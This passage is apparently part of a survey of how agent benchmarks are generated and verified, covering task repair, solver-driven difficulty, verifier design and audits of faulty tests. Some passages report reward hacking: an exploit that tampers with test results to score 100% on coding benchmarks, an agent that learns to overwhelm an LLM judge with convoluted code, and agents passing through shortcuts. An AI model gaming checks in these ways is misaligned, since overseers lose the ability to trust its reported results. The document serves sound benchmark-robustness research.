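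Repairs can also make a sound task easier, for example by adding a clarification that a capable agent wouldn't have needed. But AutoGym repairs a task only when it finds a fault, not just because an agent failed. Most of the difficulty that the repairs removed therefore probably came from faults in the tasks. Keeping only the hard tasks before the repairs would have produced a benchmark with a very large share of faulty ones.

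Noronha and colleagues also compared their repaired tasks with tasks from other sources, using the same tools:

| Source | Tasks | Hard for Claude Opus 4.6 | Hard for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 300 | 21.5% | 40.0% |
| Agent World Model | 217 | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| AutoGym, easier configuration | 297 | 10.0% | 33.4% |
| AutoGym, harder configuration | 280 | 39.0% | 70.0% |

The Agent World Model tasks were easy for both models, even though reviewers had removed 83 of the original 300 for faults. With AutoGym's harder configuration, the share of tasks that were hard for Claude was nearly twice as high as among the experts' tasks. AutoGym's settings can therefore make tasks much harder than Agent World Model's. But a higher share of hard tasks isn't necessarily better, since the experts may have been aiming for realistic tasks rather than hard ones.

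Noronha and colleagues acknowledge that broken tasks also produce low scores. They argue that their tasks measure real ability because many more of them were hard for the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, than for Claude. This argument works for the tasks that only Claude solves, since its success suggests that they are possible. It offers little support for the 109 tasks that were hard for Claude, because both models would fail a broken task. For those, the better evidence is that people inspected every remaining task.

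AutoEnv uses a similar comparison to discard worlds in which the weaker of two models consistently earns more reward. This rule assumes that the builder already knows which model should win, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at some tasks. AutoBencher searches for topics on which models rank in an unexpected order, the kind of result AutoEnv's rule would remove. An unexpected ranking is a good reason to inspect a world before deciding whether to discard it.

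### A generator working against a solver

A builder can also use an agent's results to decide what to generate next. *Automated curriculum generation through setter-solver interactions* (2020) explored this idea before language models were commonly used as agents. One program, the setter, proposes goals in simple two- and three-dimensional worlds, and another, the solver, learns to reach them. The paper argues that the setter has to account for validity, feasibility and coverage, which roughly mean that the goals are achievable, suit the solver's current ability, and vary enough that the solver doesn't keep practising the same thing.

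*General Agent* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training agents, applies the same idea to office-like tasks. A synthesizer model, GLM-5.1, creates a small world such as a day spa, with a database, tools, a request, a reference solution and a verifier. The verifier must reject the starting database and accept the result of the reference solution.

The solver, GPT-5-mini, then attempts the task 20 times. It must succeed in at least 80% of its attempts at the first task in each family. The synthesizer makes later tasks harder by adding records, conditions or misleading tools, and the target success rate falls by 20 percentage points at each level until it reaches 0–20%. This process produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 families.

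Raising difficulty in small steps makes failures easier to trace than asking for a hard task at once. If the success rate suddenly drops to zero, the synthesizer can examine the most recent change. However, the lowest band includes zero, so a task that the solver never completes could still qualify, with only the reference solution as evidence that it can be solved. The synthesizer wrote that solution with full knowledge of the database.

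Twenty attempts also give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate. A task that GPT-5-mini solves 25% of the time has about a 41% chance of scoring 20% or less and entering the hardest band. If the synthesizer keeps revising and retesting, some tasks will enter the band because the solver was unlucky. This may be why GPT-5-mini averaged 25% in the hardest band, above the intended maximum, although Prime Intellect writes that its success rates fall within the targets.

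GLM-5.1 succeeded in 79% of attempts at those hardest tasks, with a median success rate of 98% per task. This is good evidence that most of them are possible. Tasks at the limit of GPT-5-mini's ability were routine for this stronger model, which shows how much difficulty depends on the solver. Prime Intellect plans to use stronger solvers to generate harder tasks.

The spa tasks show why failures still need reading. In the hardest one, a pregnant customer named Mia asks for a massage with soft pressure. The database lists a "Prenatal Massage" with medium pressure and a "Couples Massage" with light pressure. Most of GLM-5.1's failed attempts booked the prenatal massage, but the correct answer according to the verifier is the couples massage. That answer is defensible because Mia asked for soft pressure. But she also said she had to be careful with treatments because of her pregnancy, so a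 human assistant might reasonably choose the service designed for pregnant women or ask her first, although the request includes an explicit instruction not to ask.

At the level below, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 35% of attempts and GLM-5.1 in only 10%. With 50 attempts by each, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.1, the stronger model, may have a real weakness, since in other spa tasks it often relied on general knowledge instead of checking the database. Alternatively, the task might penalise a sensible interpretation. A person reading the attempts could determine which explanation is right, but AutoEnv's rule would probably have discarded the task.

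Another spa task may contain a mistake. Prime Intellect describes the task's budget as $195, but the printed request gives $200. If the verifier enforces the lower figure, an agent that spends $198 will fail despite following the instruction. Failures like this lower the solver's success rate, which moves the task towards a harder band. A loop that rewards low success rates can therefore favour faulty tasks, just as AutoBencher's search can favour topics with wrong answer keys.

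To prevent this, AutoGym checks failed attempts for faults in the test before changing its difficulty settings. It makes a type of task easier if agents succeed less than 30% of the time and harder if they succeed more than 80% of the time. In one trial, Noronha and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b often made mistakes with dates, recurring schedules and time zones. AutoGym generated 100 tasks aimed at this weakness and kept 92.

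Of the 92 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 82 easy. People inspected the other ten and judged them all well formed. gpt-oss-120b found those ten hard too, along with nine more. AutoGym's loop had found a real difference between the models, but the size of the gap applies only to this kind of task, because AutoGym chose the subject based on where the weaker model failed.

### When every agent fails

If no agent has solved a task, a builder can at least rerun the reference solution. The reference solutions still passed in all nine *ProbeAgent* environments that no tested agent had solved. But each solution had already passed when its environment entered the collection, so the rerun mainly confirms that nothing had broken since.

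ProbeAgent's other checks suggest that many generated environments have problems even when the reference solution passes. ProbeAgent generates new environments from existing benchmark tasks and first checks that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A language model then checks the instruction, the environment and the verifier for mismatches. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the first check rejected 349 versions. The language model rejected 638 of the 1,102 that passed it, or 58%.

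The reviewer's most frequent findings were these, with some versions having several:

| Fault | Rounds |
|---|---|
| An agent could pass by a shortcut without doing the work | 565 |
| The verifier didn't check the requested outcome | 323 |
| The verifier imposed a requirement missing from the instruction | 255 |
| The instruction left out a rule the agent needed | 220 |
| An agent couldn't follow the instruction as written | 92 |

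The missing rules are the same kind of fault as the parcel company's missing memo. The shortcuts have the opposite effect, making an agent's success poor evidence that it did the work. The reviewer uses the same model as the builder, GPT-5.6-Sol, so it may have overlooked mistakes that both tend to make. Some of its objections may also have been wrong. The manual check of 20 accepted environments found a fault or ambiguity in six, so the reviewer didn't catch everything.

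ProbeAgent also classified 940 recorded errors, attributing 95.0% to the agent's work on the task, 3.1% to the harness and 1.9% to formatting. These figures describe errors that a language model had already identified and explained in failed attempts, so they do not estimate how many failures were the agent's fault.

To test those explanations, ProbeAgent builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the setting. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. A sibling might require it to query a database and save the result in a different format. If there are at least three siblings and the same mistake occurs in at least two-thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's general behaviour.

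Of 119 explanations tested this way, 20 met that standard. For another 26, the error recurred less often, and for 48 it didn't recur in any sibling. The remaining 25 had too few siblings to judge. When an error doesn't recur, the original task may have been unusually difficult or faulty, or the explanation may have been wrong. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, but the builder can use it to decide which tasks to reread.

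The test is also lenient, because an error counts for a sibling if it appears in any attempt. With three attempts at each of three siblings, an error that an agent makes at random 30% of the time would meet the standard about 73% of the time. An error classed as "general behaviour" may therefore be an occasional slip.

None of these methods can prove that a task is impossible. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets agents submit such a proof for one kind of task. The benchmark contains 43 software projects, which AI agents translated into the programming language Lean under human review. The tested agent has to write code and prove that it meets a list of precise specifications, and Lean checks every step of the proof.

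An agent that thinks something is wrong with the benchmark can try to prove one of three things instead:

- The reference program doesn't meet its specifications.
- No program could meet a particular specification.
- Several specifications contradict one another, although a program could meet each of them separately.

One project included a function for reading Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text that uses "=" to fill gaps at the end. One specification required the function to recognise "=", but another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the computer's character table, a range that includes "=". Human reviewers had missed the contradiction, but GPT-5.5 proved it in essentially one line.

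During development, this audit turned up 38 confirmed defects in 9 of the 43 projects, and Ye and colleagues repaired them all before the main evaluation. The defects affected only about 1.4% of the 2,705 specifications, but an agent has to prove every specification to complete a project, so all nine projects would have been impossible in the version of the test that supplies the reference program. Long tasks with many requirements are especially vulnerable to this because a single bad requirement is enough to spoil the whole task.

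Of the two agents that did the auditing, Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, this overlap would suggest a total of about 40 (33 × 30 / 25), leaving only one or two undiscovered. But both agents probably tend to find the same obvious defects, so the true total could be higher.

The repairs needed checking too. Seven specifications in one project lacked a necessary condition. Three claimed that combining two strings of bits preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. The other four compared counts of bits, and failed for strings so long that the count doesn't fit in 64 bits. The first attempt to repair these four still failed for such strings, and the second agent caught the mistake. Ye and colleagues then proved that the reference program met all seven corrected specifications, instead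 of only checking that the old counterexamples no longer worked.

Even after the repairs, there were ten projects that no agent completed. Nobody has proved those ten impossible, but an agent that can't find a proof of correctness might also miss a proof of impossibility. The projects may just be hard, since the agents can meet most of their specifications.

This method as it stands could work for few generated environments, because it requires a formal description of everything that counts as success. A request such as Marcus's question about whether his suppliers are "hitting the mark" has no such description. A builder could still apply the method to parts of a task, for example by checking that the conditions in a verifier don't contradict one another.

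A specification may also fail to capture what people want, even when some program can meet it. One of the projects assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its reference program uses an efficient method. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, which is much easier to prove correct. With 20 workers, that program would have to try about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments. The specifications didn't cover speed, so the agents passed even though their program would be useless for a problem of that size.

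## Building a verifier that recognises success

Even a proof checker such as Lean can check only the specifications that people write. Verifiers for office work and everyday software have the same limitation, and few are as precise as Lean. Before building one, a designer has to decide what evidence it will examine.

### Five kinds of verifier

| What the verifier does | Where it fits | Main weakness |
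|---|---|---|
| Compares an answer with a stored one | The agent has to find a fact or a number | It may reject the right answer in different words |
| Tests the final state | The agent has to change files or records | It misses actions that leave no trace or that the agent has undone |
| Reads a service's own log of actions | The agent has to send, pay or book something, or work in a certain order | It may penalise a harmless extra step |
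| Runs tests on the agent's work | The agent has to write or repair a program | It covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise |
| Has an LLM judge apply a rubric, a list of scoring criteria | The result is a report, a conversation or something else without a fixed form | It may be inconsistent, and an agent may fool it |

Many tasks need more than one kind of check. The verifier of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, can compare the final database with the one the reference solution produces, look for particular tool calls, and search the agent's messages for required information. Each task specifies which of these checks count. If the database and the conversation conflict, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recommends trusting the database.

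A check of the final state can still reject correct outcomes. OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, uses scripts for such checks, and Dong and colleagues found that 8 of its 57 recorded failures were correct outcomes.

If a verifier runs tests, the agent must not be able to tamper with them. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted whatever results the tests reported.

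LLM judges have improved. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa to measure how closely a rubric-based judge agrees with people. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge scored 0.64 on one set of runs and 0.58 on another, while two older judges scored between 0.13 and 0.44. On the second set, people agreed with one another at only 0.53 to 0.57. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a single human annotator, but people often disagree about whether an agent has succeeded.

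An agent can also learn to exploit a judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in changing environments, trained an agent using its verifier as the reward. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. Adding a check on writing style stopped this.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a verifier makes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares two verifiers, Archipelago and Gandalf, whose overall scores were statistically indistinguishable. But Archipelago rejected about 45 more criteria per evaluation than Gandalf did among those that people had judged to be met. Such mistakes deny agents credit for good work, while passing criteria that weren't met inflates the scores of weak agents and, in training, rewards them for failing.

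### A small verifier, broken twice

Suppose the parcel company's agent receives this instruction: "Send the final third-quarter report to Dana Reyes in finance, and change nothing else." The final report and an old draft are both called `Q3_report.pdf`, but they are in different folders. Another Dana works in sales. A verifier could look like this:

```
allowed = {the new message's copy in the Sent folder,
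           the mail program's list of recent files}

verify(before, after, mail_log):
    sent = messages in mail_log since the run began
    if count(sent) ≠ 1:                                 return FAIL
    message = sent[0]
    if message.recipients ≠ {address of Dana Reyes}:    return FAIL
    if count(message.attachments) ≠ 1:                  return FAIL
    if message.attachments[0].contents
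           ≠ before.files["reports/Q3_report.pdf"]:     return FAIL
    if differences(before, after) − allowed ≠ {}:       return FAIL
    return PASS
```

`before` and `after` are copies of all the company's files and records, and `mail_log` is the mail server's own record of outgoing messages. The log matters because an agent could send the report to the wrong Dana, delete that message from its Sent folder, and then send the report to the right one. The final state would look correct, but the log would contain both messages.

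To produce a false pass, replace the comparison of contents with a comparison of file names:

```
    if message.attachments[0].name ≠ "Q3_report.pdf":   return FAIL
```

An agent that attaches the old draft now passes, because both files have the same name.

Restoring the original line and removing the list of recent files from `allowed` produces a false fail. The reference script sends the report with a single command and doesn't change that list. An agent that picks the file in the mail program's window adds an entry to the list, so it fails even though Dana has the right report.

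The "change nothing else" condition is also easy to forget. If the verifier doesn't check it, an agent could delete the draft and still pass. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looks for such gaps in two existing benchmarks.

### EnvScaler's checklists

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, generate a verifier from a checklist. A language model first writes a world's starting data and then a task that fits it. Next, it splits the task into K conditions and writes a small function for each. Each function reads the final state and returns true or false, and the agent's score is

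score = (number of functions that return true) / K

Song and colleagues prefer this to comparing the agent's tool calls with a stored sequence, because a task often has several valid solutions. They also argue that a language model can write several small checks more easily than one large one. The functions cost about 2.4 cents per task.

Partial credit causes problems when some conditions are true from the start. A checklist for Dana's report might have five conditions: Dana receives a message, the final report is attached, nobody else receives anything, the files are unchanged, and the other records are unchanged. An agent that does nothing meets the last three and scores 60%. An agent that sends Dana the draft scores 80%. Requiring every condition would be safer for a benchmark.

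EnvScaler tests its tools thoroughly but does not test its verifiers in the same way. One language model makes 100 calls to each world's tools, another checks the results, and the system discards worlds in which fewer than 85% of the calls behave as expected. This removed 75 of 266 worlds. The evidence that the verifiers work is that stronger models score higher on a sample of 50 tasks, but a verification function that wrongly fails every model would leave the ranking unchanged. Agent World Model used two models to review EnvScaler's tasks, and they judged around half of the tasks impossible.

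Asking a coding assistant to write the verifier without guidance doesn't work well either. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had assistants write code to evaluate 20 existing agents, a looser job than verifying one task. Only 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. Detailed instructions, templates and up-to-date documentation raised this to 65%. Without that help, the assistants often planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords.

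### How Veritas generates verifiers

Veritas also guides a coding agent, but its output is a verifier for a specific task. The agent sees the instruction and the starting environment. It doesn't see a reference solution, the official tests or any attempt at the task. The process has four steps:

1. An adapter packages the task and states what evidence the verifier will receive later. For τ²-bench, this is the conversation and the database before and after it. For Terminal-Bench, it is only the files that the tested agent leaves behind.
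2. The coding agent explores the starting environment and writes the verifier. In the main experiments, the agent is OpenCode, an open-source harness, running GLM-5.2.
3. A program probes the verifier. On Terminal-Bench it runs the verifier in the task's environment, while on τ²-bench it only confirms that the file loads. If the verifier crashes or passes an attempt known to be wrong, the coding agent gets one chance to rewrite it.
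4. Veritas delivers the verifier, and a separate program later runs it on attempts at the task.

Other harnesses can follow the same steps. Veritas adds an evidence header, a library of rules and a set of authoring principles.

The evidence header lists the evidence available to the verifier and forbids checks that depend on anything else. It also gives the final state priority over the conversation. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. Veritas's verifier required a record of the identity check in the database, while the one plain OpenCode wrote accepted a conversation in which the customer gave her date of birth, even though the database recorded no check.

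The library contains 19,603 rules, mostly about finance and law, that cover requirements a task leaves unstated. In an airline task, a silver member wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Plain Claude Code looked at existing bookings, concluded that the allowance was zero and marked an agent that had correctly booked one bag as having failed. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a rule from another task that gave silver members two free bags in a higher fare class, and guessed that her fare class would allow one.

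The nine authoring principles replace the tests that a programmer would normally run. For example, they require the verifier to judge results instead of methods, to fail an agent that only claims success, and to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. In one scientific task, the agent must produce a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files include a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that the output was a point on the plate, so it passed the placeholder. Veritas's verifier simulated damage at three points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and required an output within 3 cm of the damage, so the placeholder would fail.

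Zhang and colleagues developed these additions partly by trial and error. They tested 32 changes and kept four, two of which became authoring principles. The other two affected only benchmarks they left out of the final comparison.

### How well Veritas's verifiers work

To measure quality, Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers with the official ones using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

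Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. If half the attempts are correct and the verifiers agree on 90% of all attempts, κ is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A missing verdict counts as a wrong one.

The attempts were mostly artificial, such as the reference solution, an empty run, and the reference with a step missing or a file damaged. Zhang and colleagues first checked the official verdicts and excluded those they found to be wrong. With GLM-5.2 in every harness, the results were:

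| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven other harnesses | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.164 (Gemini CLI) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.396 (Gemini CLI) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 (Codex CLI) | −0.043 (Terminus 2) |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | −0.201 (pi) |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but each figure comes from a single run. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, more than any of Veritas's leads. Its consistency across the benchmarks is more persuasive than the size of its leads, especially since Zhang and colleagues added Terminal-Bench and TB-Science after they had finished designing the three additions. On two other benchmarks, where the verifier only picks the better of two responses, Veritas was right 92% and 98% of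 the time, compared with 93.3% and 98% for the best other harnesses.

The additions also helped in other harnesses, though less reliably, improving five of eight results across Codex CLI and Claude Code. Claude Code's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 0.238 to 0.586, largely because it had often failed to produce a working verifier without them. Its score on τ²-bench fell from 0.726 to 0.688.

Veritas beat each developer's own harness on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with GPT-5.6-sol it did worse than OpenAI's Codex CLI on the three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues could compare.

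Removing the authoring principles lowered Veritas's score on τ²-bench from 0.787 to 0.250, below plain OpenCode's 0.563. With the extra information but without the principles, the coding agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts. Removing the library lowered the score to 0.472, and removing the evidence header lowered it to 0.726. The library's airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks, and its banking entries are the titles of τ²-bench's own policy documents. The library may therefore help less in a new domain, unless the generator wrote the world's policies and can supply them.

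The most serious weakness of Veritas's verifiers is that they are too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they correctly rejected 97% of the runs in which nothing was done and 89% of the cut or damaged solutions, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An agent that solved all 33 tasks exactly as the references do would score 45%.

Some verifiers also seem better than they are because the wrong attempts were easy to spot. One task requires an exact list of positions in several proteins. Two of Veritas's verifiers, written with different models, matched the official test's results on all seven attempts, but they checked little more than the format and whether each position held a particular amino acid. The six wrong attempts had missing or damaged answer files, and a wrong guess in the correct format would probably have passed.

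### How often existing verifiers err

Zhang and colleagues also looked for mistakes in official verifiers by running attempts that should pass or fail. They tested τ²-bench's verifier on 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 of them, it accepted at least one attempt that fell just short, for example by missing a required step. Another 24 tasks should leave the database unchanged, and an agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of them.

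A language model read the scoring programs of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult professional tasks, and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. Zhang and colleagues tested 70 of these by running attempts designed to expose them. The runs confirmed 36 faults and refuted two. The rest were inconclusive, mostly because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' setup.

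The confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks (33%). The total would be 62 if it included faults that nobody confirmed by running them. One scoring program checks a medical survival analysis by searching the agent's script for five text patterns, and it passes a script that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, by removing one block of changes at a time from each correct patch. In 36 of 106 tasks (34%), at least one incomplete patch still got full marks, though some of the missing blocks may have been unnecessary. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the official tests accepted 90 altered solutions, and a manual review found that 75 of them still met every requirement.

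MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use tools, uses one LLM judge to score all its tasks. When the judge scored the same answer twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks (14%). It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

Other audits started from failures. In the one by Dong and colleagues, 15.3% of the recorded failures on five computer-use benchmarks were wrong verdicts.

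In Buchanan and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, language models examined the task files, records of agents' runs and user complaints, then proposed repairs for people to review. The models had flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired, along with 15 that didn't need repair. After the repairs, the pass rates of five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, because agents had often been solving them without getting credit.

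In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe building ReviveBench, which has ten tasks about getting broken software to run again and thirteen about rebuilding engineering and business software from a specification. They found 28 verifier defects in the process, including 24 false fails and two false passes. They had initially blamed the model in all but one case.

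Liu and colleagues exposed some of these faults by solving each problem exactly as specified. In four cases, the prescribed method could not meet the verifier's accuracy requirement. They found other faults when several models gave the same "wrong" answer. For example, three models produced identical currency figures that didn't match the reference, which used a scale factor missing from the specification.

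One of the false passes came from a task on simulating fluid flow. A 134-line program that didn't simulate anything could get full marks by copying formulas from the specification and reporting zero for one of its own errors, which the verifier should have calculated itself.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for contradictions between a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring program and environment configuration, without running the task. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one, the instruction asked for molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the scoring program searched for drug names.

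Experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench, and Tu and colleagues broke those revisions down into 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of them, while the best single model identified 13. The check cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task, but produced 383 reports for people to sort through. The figures cover defects in any part of a task, so they don't measure how often verifiers make mistakes.

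The audits disagree about whether official verifiers are too lenient or too strict, mainly because they checked them in different ways. Zhang and colleagues mostly tried to get wrong attempts accepted, and found many false passes. Dong and colleagues examined only failed attempts, so false fails were the only verifier errors they could find. Liu and colleagues also found many of their defects by investigating failed attempts.

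Zhang and colleagues conclude that official verifiers tend to be lenient while generated ones tend to be strict, but their selection of tasks exaggerates the contrast. On Terminal-Bench, they excluded 22 tasks whose reference solution failed the official tests, attributing those failures to their own setup. Every remaining official verifier therefore accepted the reference solution, whereas the generated ones could still reject it.

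### Comparing hand-made and generated verifiers

These audits provide more evidence about hand-made benchmarks than generated ones. People wrote the checks for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and researchers wrote the scripts for the five computer-use benchmarks. Human experts had reviewed both ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench. ReviveBench is a mixture, because the researchers used an AI coding assistant throughout. MCP-Atlas uses an LLM judge but scores answers against stored factual claims. Zhang and colleagues don't say who wrote the scoring programs for Agents' Last Exam.

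Fault rates for generated verifiers are in a similar range. Graduate students judged 24% of the verifiers for recreated websites wrong, and a manual check found a fault or ambiguity in 6 of 20 *ProbeAgent* environments. Both samples are small and, unlike Zhang and colleagues, those reviewers didn't construct attempts designed to trick the verifiers. Such attempts would probably reveal more faults in the generated verifiers.

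Generated verifiers can be very accurate when the result has a precise definition. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that check proposed counterexamples to altered theorems. A mathematically trained author reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and traced no mistake to a faulty program, which suggests an error rate below about 2%. These are static questions, though, so the verifier doesn't have to check for side effects such as damaged files or an email sent to the wrong person.

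### Four tests for a new verifier

A builder can test a verifier by running it on attempts whose correct verdict is already known:

1. **The untouched world must fail.** This catches a verifier that passes everything and a task whose goal is already met. As with WildAWM's similar gate, a task that calls for a refusal also has to require an explanation.
2. **The reference solution must pass, every time.** This catches missing files, unreachable thresholds and verdicts that vary at random. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, keeps a task only if its reference solution earns full marks. This test can't catch a mistake that the reference and the verifier share.
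3. **Altered references must fail.** The builder removes a step, changes a value slightly or damages an output file. This catches requirements that the verifier doesn't check. A person should review any altered solution that passes, since it may still be correct.
4. **A second correct route must pass.** This catches a verifier that demands the reference's method when only the result matters.

The builder can also test whether the altered references are varied enough. Zhang and colleagues delete one check from the verifier at a time and see whether any attempt now gets the wrong verdict. If none does, the builder needs more attempts.

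Applied to the task about Dana's report, the tests give these verdicts:

| Attempt | Correct verdict | Verifier that compares only file names | Verifier that forbids changes to the recent-files list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The reference script sends the report | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The script attaches the draft instead | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| The script writes to the other Dana | Fail | Fail | Fail |
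| An agent picks the right file in the mail program | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

Both broken verifiers pass the first two tests, the ones Prime Intellect requires for General Agent. Detecting the false pass needs an altered reference, and detecting the false fail needs a second route.

The second route, a valid solution that differs from the reference, is the hardest to generate. Zhang and colleagues made such solutions for τ²-bench by adding a harmless step, such as an extra lookup, to the reference. No τ²-bench verifier rejected them, but solutions that close to the reference are an easy test. Agents that have never seen the reference are a better source. For example, when WildAWM's two LLM judges accept an attempt that the verifier rejects, a person could check whether the verifier was wrong.

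## Whether scores on generated environments can be trusted

A task can be solvable and have an accurate verifier, yet still measure the wrong thing. If the parcel company's computer holds only six files, the quarterly report task mainly tests whether an agent can follow instructions, although the builder may want to know whether the agent could do a clerk's job. To find out what a generated test measures, somebody has to compare it with something outside it, such as tasks that people wrote or work that people need done.

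### Comparing generated tasks with human-made ones

The makers of ClawEnvKit tried such a comparison. Claw-Eval contains 104 human-written tasks for assistants that handle email, calendars and files. For each one, Li and colleagues generated a new task that uses the same services but doesn't reuse the original instruction or scoring rules. They also generated a larger set of 1,040 tasks, and rated all three:

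| | Claw-Eval | Generated, small set | Generated, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid structure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coherence (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.54 |
| Time to build | 208 hours (estimate) | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |

Li and colleagues conclude that the generated tasks match or exceed the human-made ones and cost 13,800 times less. But a program checked the tasks' structure, for example whether the scoring weights add up to one, and no person rated the tasks. ClawEnvKit discards any task that keeps failing this check, so its 100% pass rate was guaranteed.

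An LLM judge supplied the other two ratings. Coherence measures whether the tools and the scoring rules fit the instruction. The judge could read the generated tasks' scoring rules but not Claw-Eval's, which are part of the program code. Li and colleagues give this as the reason the generated tasks scored higher on coherence, so the higher scores are poor evidence that those tasks are better.

The clarity ratings don't have this problem, but the difference is small, and a language model may give higher ratings to instructions that another language model wrote. Clearer instructions also don't always make a better test, since real requests are often vague.

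Using a second judge helps only a little. *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates benchmarks for scientific agents, had two LLM judges rate generated and human-curated benchmarks. Both rated the generated ones higher in every field. Their agreement makes it less likely that one judge's bias produced the result, but both could share that bias.

The reported 13,800-fold cost saving also looks too high. A generated task costs about 7.7 cents, so a human-written one would have to cost about $1,060, or $530 an hour for the two hours that Li and colleagues assume it takes. The saving in hours is about 116-fold.

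### A small model ahead of a large one

Stronger models should usually do better on a sound test. On the full generated set, GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models at the time:

| Model | Tasks without a safety violation | Completion | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.3% | 48.9 | 54.9 |
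| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% | 49.7 | 52.4 |

The score for each task is

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery)

Safety is 0 if the agent breaks a safety rule and 1 otherwise. Recovery is the share of injected errors that the agent overcomes, and every model scored 100%. Applying the formula to the averages gives 52.2 for Opus and 55.2 for GPT-5-nano, close to the published scores. If Opus had matched GPT-5-nano's safety rate, it would have scored about 55.8, slightly ahead of GPT-5-nano.

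The order of these two models therefore depends on the safety rules. Opus broke a safety rule in about 132 tasks and GPT-5-nano did so in about 70, a difference too large to be due to chance. Opus may have taken more forbidden actions, but some of the rules only search the agent's report for certain words. In one database recovery task, the score drops to zero if the report contains "password", so an agent that wrote "no passwords were exposed" would score zero. A model that writes fuller reports may break such rules more often without doing anything unsafe.

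The nearly equal completion scores also need an explanation, because Opus should have been well ahead. Each task allowed 20 rounds of tool calls and 300 seconds, which may have penalised a slower, more thorough model. The harness may matter too. Li and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, in nine different harnesses, and its score ranged from 53.2 to 69.0. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models they compared. Even Haiku's lowest score was above Opus's.

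The recovery score adds the same 20 points to every run that breaks no safety rule. An agent that does nothing encounters no errors, which also counts as full recovery, so it would get at least 20 points per task.

Another benchmark of office workflows, *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), ranks Opus 4.6 first with 66.7% and GPT-5.4 second with 63.8%. Its tasks and scoring differ from ClawEnvKit's, so this doesn't prove the ClawEnvKit ranking wrong.

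A better test would run Opus and GPT-5-nano in the same full-featured harness, on both the 104 generated tasks and their human-written counterparts, and have people read every recorded safety violation. If most of Opus's violations were just harmless words, the verifier would be at fault. If GPT-5-nano did better than Opus only on the generated tasks, the generator would be the likely cause. Li and colleagues already paired the tasks, but their results tables cover only the generated ones.

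### Models taking tests they wrote

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ClawEnvKit's tasks, and Claude Haiku judged part of each result. This could have favoured the Claude models, since there is good evidence that models do better on questions they wrote themselves.

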